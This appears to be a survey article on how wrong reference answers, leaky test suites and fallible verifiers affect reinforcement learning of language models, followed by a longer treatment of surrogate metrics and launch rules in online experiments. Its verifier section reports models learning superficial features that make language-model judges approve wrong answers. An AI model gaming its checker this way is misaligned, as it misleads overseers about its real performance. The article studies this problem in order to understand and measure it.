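The harm done by a wrong reference answer depends on whether the model ever gives that answer. If it never does, all its answers earn zero reward and it learns nothing from the question. If it sometimes does, training makes the wrong answer more likely. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (2026) therefore analyses wrong references that the model can produce, and tracks the ratio between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers during training.

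In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) created such errors by using a model's own wrong answers as references. Performance fell steadily as the share of wrong references rose. Losses were measurable at 20% to 30%, and Zhu and Kang found no safe level. Gupta and Joshi report that the average loss over five sets of maths problems was 1.5 points with 10% wrong references and 9.8 points when all of them were wrong. They explain the difference from the more optimistic studies by noting that Lv, Plesner and their colleagues reversed rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang's errors followed the model's own mistakes.

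Incomplete software tests also cause systematic errors, because a bad program that passes them will pass every time. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) measured the damage from tests that developers actually use. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps on 250 Python tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a newer set (about a hundred per task). The experiment was repeated with five random seeds, and the main analysis was fixed in advance.

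The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but on new tasks the two sets of models differed by only 0.2 points, and the upper limit of the estimated loss was 0.75 points. Trivial false positives do not explain this small difference. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the newer ones, and judged about 48% to be wrong. The others failed for reasons such as faults in the newer tests.

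The share of rewarded programs that were false positives stayed at about 15% throughout training. It also did not grow in longer, 800-step runs with two other small models, although the test could rule out moderate growth for only one of them. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so Zhang concludes that the rewards mostly selected existing mistakes and did not produce new ones.

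In the "python" experiment, the word earns a reward on every question, so each success makes the model more likely to use it on the next one. A missing test for one task, by contrast, rewards a bug that usually has no use in other tasks. When right and wrong programs both pass, they also earn the same reward, so the wrong ones gain no advantage.

Zhang's result is only partly reassuring. Even with the better tests, the models improved by less than three points on new Python tasks, so there was little improvement for the errors to prevent. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might also find weaknesses that many tests share.

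### How well the simple model holds up

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of an error determines the kind of outcome, while its rate determines how bad that outcome is. In Ting and Hung's model, too, random errors and errors with a lasting direction have different effects even when they are equally common. But a systematic error changes where training settles only when the model can produce the answers that the checker overrates and the rewards make those answers more common.

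Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give exact conditions for this, assuming that the checker never rejects a right answer. Let a be the share of answers that the checker accepts, and h the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of right answers is then a(1 − h). The reward rises while correctness falls when

a × (rate of increase of h) > (1 − h) × (rate of increase of a)

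For example, if a rises from 50% to 60% while h rises from 10% to 30%, the share of right answers falls from 45% to 42%.

Moya and colleagues identify two influences on h. First, accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to how common they already are, so a common error tends to reinforce itself. Second, the changes that make right answers more likely than rejected ones may also favour accepted errors over right answers, or right answers over accepted errors. If they favour right answers strongly enough, h falls even though the checker keeps rewarding the errors. This may have happened with "let me verify", which was fairly rare and was associated with bad answers.

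The rewards alone do not show which of these is happening. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record would look the same if every accepted answer were right, so detecting wrong answers that were accepted requires checking correctness separately.

Real checkers sometimes reject right answers and sometimes accept wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi find that programs that compare answers with a reference mostly make the first error, while language models acting as judges mostly make the second. On one set of maths problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language-model judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes a way to find such errors without a human judge, by altering a reference answer. The checker is wrong if it rejects an altered answer that is still equivalent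 to the original, or accepts one whose meaning has changed.

The results above suggest that a judge's false positives are the greater danger if the model can learn to trigger them. Many judges approve answers with certain superficial features regardless of content, and several research groups have seen models discover such features during training. In one case that Gupta and Joshi cite, five of ten training runs collapsed. Overall accuracy is only a rough guide to this danger. In another set of experiments, judges that were up to 81% accurate left the model worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

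False negatives also harm training. When Xu and colleagues corrected the false rejections of a rule-based maths checker, the trained model's score rose from 51.8 to 54.5. Gupta and Joshi still consider it reasonable to prefer rule-based checkers because they resist exploitation.

All these conclusions rest on narrow evidence. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Most of the tasks were mathematical, few models had more than 32 billion parameters, and several central results came from a single run. The training data of some Qwen models probably also included the test problems. When given the first 60% of each problem in a popular maths test, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 55% of the problems word for word, compared with 4% for a Llama model.

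In one experiment, completely random rewards raised the same Qwen model's score on this test by 21 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29. Random rewards have J = 0, so the theory predicts no systematic improvement from them. Llama models gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about whether the gain came from memorised problems, a side effect of the training algorithm, or the model's existing strengths. Until they settle this, a Qwen model's improvement on an old maths test is weak evidence that the checker's rewards were informative.

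## Choosing how much bias to accept

The break-even rule gives the largest offset a company can accept, but the company still has to find its surrogate's actual offset, μ. That requires knowing where the true objective peaks, and companies usually adopt a surrogate because they cannot measure the true objective well. Ting and Hung call the practical choice between bias and variance an open question. Other researchers have tackled parts of it, mostly using past tests that recorded both metrics.

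### Estimating the offset from past tests

For a product with one setting, we can in principle find μ by plotting measured effects against the setting. Lowering the setting by one notch changes the true objective by about r x, so the measured effects on the true objective scatter around a straight line that crosses zero at the true optimum. The surrogate's effects scatter around a second line, which crosses zero at the surrogate's optimum. The distance between the two crossings is μ.

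Most past tests took place far from the optimum. In the base example, ten thousand tests spread evenly between −10 and 10 notches would locate the true optimum with a standard error of about 1 notch. If the tests were spread between 10 and 30 notches instead, the standard error would be about 3.6 notches, because we would have to extend the line well beyond the data. Any departure from a parabola in the untested region would add an error that we could not detect from these tests.

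Real products rarely have a single setting, so companies usually look at how the effects on the surrogate and the objective correlate across many past changes. But this correlation can fall as the product improves. For the earlier surrogate with μ = 6 and γ = 2, the true effects on the two metrics have a correlation of 0.99 while the setting moves between 30 and 10 notches, but only 0.50 once the loop has settled around the surrogate's optimum. A company that relied on its early tests would conclude that the surrogate was almost perfect.

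Noise can also make a surrogate look better than it is. If unusually active users happen to land in the treatment group, they raise clicks and retention together, even if the change does nothing. Sigerson and colleagues suggest demonstrating this by reassigning users to groups at random and recomputing the "effects". The effects on different metrics will still correlate strongly across tests, although none of them is real.

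Tripuraneni and colleagues remove this false correlation by using the fact that

covariance of measured effects = covariance of true effects + covariance of noise

The variation among users within each test gives the noise covariance, so a statistical model can recover the covariance of the true effects. In one simulated example, the true effects on the surrogate and the long-term outcome have a correlation of 0.2, while the noise has a correlation of 0.7 and twice the variance. The measured effects would then have a correlation of about 0.53. Noise correlations can be nearly this high in practice. In 307 tests of a recommender, many surrogates had noise that correlated at about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term outcome.

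The method assumes that effects in new tests come from the same distribution as effects in old ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues warn that it may work badly when conditions change a great deal, and in a launch loop the company's own progress changes the conditions.

The available tests may also be unrepresentative. According to Sigerson and colleagues, teams usually stop ordinary tests early if the effects are very large in either direction, and platforms reserve long tests for their most important changes. Platforms therefore have little long-term data on obviously harmful changes. Workshop participants thought that a surrogate learned from one type of change, such as notifications, could be very misleading for another, such as ranking.

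### Blending the surrogate with the true objective

Sometimes a company can measure the true objective during the test, but only noisily. It then doesn't have to choose between the two metrics. Chou proposes a weighted average of the two measured effects, with weights that maximise the expected true gain from launches. For reasonably large tests, the best weights are approximately proportional to

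(T + (1 + c²)N)⁻¹ g

T is the matrix of variances and covariances of the true effects across past tests. N is the corresponding matrix for the noise in one test, and its entries are inversely proportional to the number of users. The list g contains the covariance of each metric's true effects with the true effects on the objective, and c is the launch threshold. The exponent denotes the inverse of the matrix in brackets. We multiply g by this inverse to get the weights, then scale them to add up to 1.

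If c were zero, these weights would best predict the true effect from the two measurements. A stricter threshold penalises noise more, because a noisy blend needs a larger measured gain to pass.

The simulation settings in Chou's paper show how the weights change. True effects have a standard deviation of 1 on the surrogate and 0.1 on the objective, with a correlation of 0.8. The surrogate is much more precise relative to the size of its effects. For n users in each group and a threshold of 1.645, the formula gives

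surrogate's weight : objective's weight = 8.9/n : (0.0036 − 2.9/n)

The 0.0036 term, which is part of the weight on the true objective, is the only one that does not shrink as the test grows. It equals the product of the variances of the two true effects minus the square of their covariance, so it would be zero if the effects were perfectly correlated. They aren't, so the weight shifts to the true objective in large tests.

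The table shows the surrogate's weight and the probability of launching a change that has no effect on the true objective. Deciding on the true objective alone would give a probability of 5%.

| Users per group | Surrogate's weight in the blend | False launches, surrogate alone | False launches, blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 28% | 28% |
| 5,000 | 0.37 | 39% | 30% |
| 20,000 | 0.11 | 45% | 21% |

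Larger tests make the surrogate's false launches more common, because they detect real improvements in the surrogate that do nothing for the objective. With the blend, false launches eventually become less common as tests grow, but their rate is still far from 5% at 20,000 users. The surrogate influences the blend more than its weight of 0.11 suggests, because true effects on the surrogate are ten times as large as those on the objective.

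Chou simulated programmes of 100 tests, with 1,000 to 20,000 users in each group. The blend produced larger total gains than either metric alone at every group size, and also when the true effects had heavy tails.

At Netflix, Chou applied the method to 15 tests with 50 treatment groups, using clicks as the surrogate for plays. Clicks were about six times as sensitive as plays, measured by the spread of measured effects relative to their standard error. With five million users in each group, the best blend gave clicks a weight of 52%. Below about two million users per group, it used only clicks, and at 25 million it gave plays a weight of about 90%. Clicks alone did better than plays alone at every group size in the data, and the blend did at least as well as clicks. These gains are estimates from a model fitted to the same 15 tests, so they do not measure how well the blend works on new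 tests.

According to Chou, for thresholds between 1 and about 2.41, the expected gain per user falls as a test grows. Testing another idea is then better than enlarging existing tests, provided equally good ideas are available. With a stricter threshold, larger tests may be worthwhile. The worse the surrogate, the stronger the case for fewer, larger tests instead of many small ones.

### Evaluating a launch rule on past tests

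Besides a metric, a launch rule may include a threshold and conditions that protect other metrics. Chou and colleagues evaluate the whole rule by asking how much the true objective would have improved if the company had applied the rule to every past test.

The obvious method is to apply the rule to the old data and add up the measured effects of the winners. As mentioned earlier, the winner's curse makes this estimate too high, however many tests the company has. Suppose a rule launches any change that appears to improve the surrogate. The naive estimate of its average gain is then proportional to

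covariance of true effects + covariance of noise

but the real gain is proportional to the first term alone. With the default settings in their simulations, including a million users in each group, the two terms are equal and the naive estimate is twice the real gain.

The naive method can even favour the wrong surrogate. For example, noise links clicks with retention, but a change that only adds clickbait won't improve retention.

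To remove this bias, Chou and colleagues choose each winner using some of the users and measure its effect on the rest. Their full method, cross-validation, divides the users into several parts, called folds, and measures the effect on each fold in turn.

Cross-validation slightly underestimates the gain, because it chooses each winner using data from fewer users than the company would have. With the same simulation settings, the estimate is 23% too low with two folds and 3.5% with ten.

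The correction changed how two proposed rules compared at Netflix. One required a significant gain in a new surrogate. The other accepted a significant gain in either the old or the new surrogate, then chose the option that scored highest on the new one. The second rule looked far better than the first under the naive method, but about equally good under cross-validation. The estimated 33% improvement over the existing rule was promising but uncertain, with p-values between 0.07 and 0.09.

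Evaluating a rule by replaying old tests assumes that one launch does not change the effects available in other tests. Chou and colleagues consider this reasonable for many modest changes to different parts of a service. The assumption fails in Ting and Hung's model, where every launch changes the value of the next proposal. Replaying old tests can therefore show which rule would have chosen best among those proposals, but not where the product would eventually have ended up under that rule.

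### When a surrogate misses part of the effect

*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* examines how surrogates fail within a single test. It compares seven estimation methods on eleven kinds of simulated data, repeating each case up to 2,000 times. The main comparison has 10,000 users, with short-term signals available for all of them and the long-term outcome for 20%.

One method, the *surrogate index*, trains a model on the users whose outcomes are known, predicts everyone's outcome from the short-term signals, and compares the predictions between groups. Another, PPI++, uses the same predictions but corrects them:

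estimate = measured difference among users with known outcomes + λ × (predicted difference among all users − predicted difference among users with known outcomes)

If the users with known outcomes are a random sample, the bracket averages about zero however bad the predictions are. The predictions can therefore reduce noise without adding systematic error. The method sets λ to minimise the variance.

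When the short-term signals captured the whole effect, the surrogate index reduced the typical error by a factor of 2.9 compared with using only the known outcomes, and PPI++ reduced it by a factor of 1.4. In a version with two-week outcomes and users who joined over four weeks, PPI++ saved about half a week of waiting, and the surrogate index saved three and a half weeks.

The results were very different when part of the effect bypassed the signals. The table shows how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true effect.

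| Share of the effect that bypasses the signals | Surrogate index | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.8% | 95.2% |
| 20% | 68.2% | 95.5% |
| 40% | 2.1% | 95.7% |

A company can check for the problem by testing whether the two methods disagree, but this check often misses harmful bias. With 10,000 users and 20% of the effect missing, it raised an alarm in only about 14% of simulations. At that sample size, a missing share between about 9% and 37% seriously damaged the surrogate index but went undetected more than half the time. With 100,000 users, the range was about 3% to 16%. A larger test detects smaller biases, but it also narrows the confidence interval, so smaller biases become harmful.

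Real data showed the same difficulty. In an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, an index based on website visits underestimated the effect on purchases by 25%, and the check detected the error in 11% of trials. In an advertising experiment with 14 million users, the index's estimate was 49% too low, and the check always detected the error. But in random subsamples of 10,000 to 300,000 users, it did so only about a fifth to a quarter of the time.

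PPI++ can also be biased, because the first outcomes to arrive come from the users who joined first. When the effect grew during enrolment in a way the signals missed, PPI++ underestimated it by 34%. When outcomes were rare, in a 30,000-user subsample of the advertising data, its 95% interval contained the true effect only 85% of the time. If a company trained its index on old data and the relationship between signal and outcome then strengthened from 0.5 to 0.7, the index's interval contained the true effect only 31% of the time.

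For launch decisions, however, the biased methods did better. In simulated portfolios of 200 small tests, a company that used only known outcomes lost 84% of the achievable gains. PPI++ reduced the loss to 74%, and the surrogate index reduced it to about 40%. An index that misses part of an effect but gets its direction right attenuates the estimate, and its precision lets the company launch many more good changes.

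The surrogate index still had the smaller loss when 10% of the changes moved the surrogate and the objective in opposite directions, although its loss rose to 55% and the average number of harmful launches per portfolio rose from 0.23 to 3.16. A mature product may face many more of these conflicting changes. In the loop with μ = 6 and γ = 2, the two metrics never move in opposite directions while the setting is between 30 and 10 notches, but they do so about 46% of the time after the loop has settled. The portfolio results therefore support using surrogates mainly in the early stages.

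### Long-term evaluation in practice

The platforms in Sigerson and colleagues' workshop mostly prefer simple surrogates. Participants agreed that the short-term value of the long-term metric is often hard to beat, at least for deciding what to launch. They were wary of complicated indices, partly because a team will stop trusting an index if it cannot explain why the index moved. Simple surrogates work less well for rare events such as travel bookings, for radically new products, and where raising revenue now reduces engagement later.

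They also preferred to learn surrogates from experiments rather than ordinary user data. People with more free time use a service more both this week and next year, but that doesn't mean increasing this week's use will keep them. In a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, methods based on ordinary user data often gave biased estimates of long-term effects, sometimes with the wrong sign. But learning a surrogate from experiments alone requires at least as many long tests as the surrogate has components, and many companies have too few.

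Even a few long tests can show whether an existing surrogate works. At least seven of the platforms run some tests of individual features for three months or more, and the participants concluded that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment. But teams often keep improving the feature during a long test, so the final result describes a sequence of versions. Short tests tend to include too many of the most active users, who may respond differently from everyone else.

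### A schedule for a maturing product

These results suggest starting with a fast, precise surrogate and a loose threshold, then moving to larger tests, closer measures of the true objective and stricter thresholds as the product matures. We can check part of this schedule with Ting and Hung's formulas. Suppose the product starts 30 notches from its optimum, the surrogate has μ = 6 and γ = 2, the threshold stays at 1.645, and the company has enough users for 5,000 tests of ordinary size.

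| Use of the same total number of users | Final shortfall |
|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary tests of the surrogate | 0.24 |
| 5,000 ordinary tests of the true objective | 0.12 |
| 1,250 tests of the true objective, each four times as large | 0.09 |
| 1,000 ordinary tests of the surrogate, then 1,000 tests of the true objective, each four times as large | 0.07 |

The schedule does best, though most of its advantage over the surrogate comes from measuring the true objective in large tests. Using the surrogate early would matter more if its tests were also quicker.

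One objection is that late effects are the smallest and hardest to measure, so a mature product seems to need a precise surrogate more than a new product does. Chou's formula partly supports this. If all true effects were half as large, the surrogate's weight at 20,000 users would rise from 0.11 to 0.37. A stricter threshold also increases the surrogate's weight. With 5,000 users and the original effects, raising the threshold from 1.645 to 3 increases the weight from 0.37 to 0.70, and the company would need 2.7 times as many users to bring it back down.

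However, these calculations assume that the surrogate's correlation with the true objective stays the same. If the correlation also fell from 0.8 to 0.4 when the effects halved, the surrogate's weight would stay at about a tenth. The company should therefore estimate the correlation from recent tests and rely little on old ones.

The company can also make late effects easier to measure by comparing settings that are far apart. Suppose the loop has settled six notches above the true optimum. Lowering the setting by one notch improves the objective by only 0.055 standard errors, and a test would need about 2,000 times the usual number of users to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% threshold. If the company instead compares settings ten notches above and ten notches below the current one, the lower setting is better by 1.2 standard errors, and the test needs only about four times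 the usual number of users. If the company knows the curvature of the objective, it can also use the result to work out how far to move the setting.

The wide comparison in this test would give half the users a much worse product, for months if the objective takes that long to measure. The method also relies on the curve being symmetrical. If the objective were four times as steep above the optimum as below it, as in the earlier notification example, a comparison centred on the optimum would make the best setting look about two notches too low. The company should follow up with a narrower comparison before moving the product all the way.

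The company can use the surrogate for most decisions and measure the true objective in occasional long tests to correct the direction. Occasional use of a correct checker helped in a similar way in the language-model experiments. If even wide comparisons are too noisy or expensive, keeping the surrogate may be reasonable, because a larger offset is worth accepting when the alternative is noisier. But further gains in the surrogate are then weak evidence that the product is still improving.
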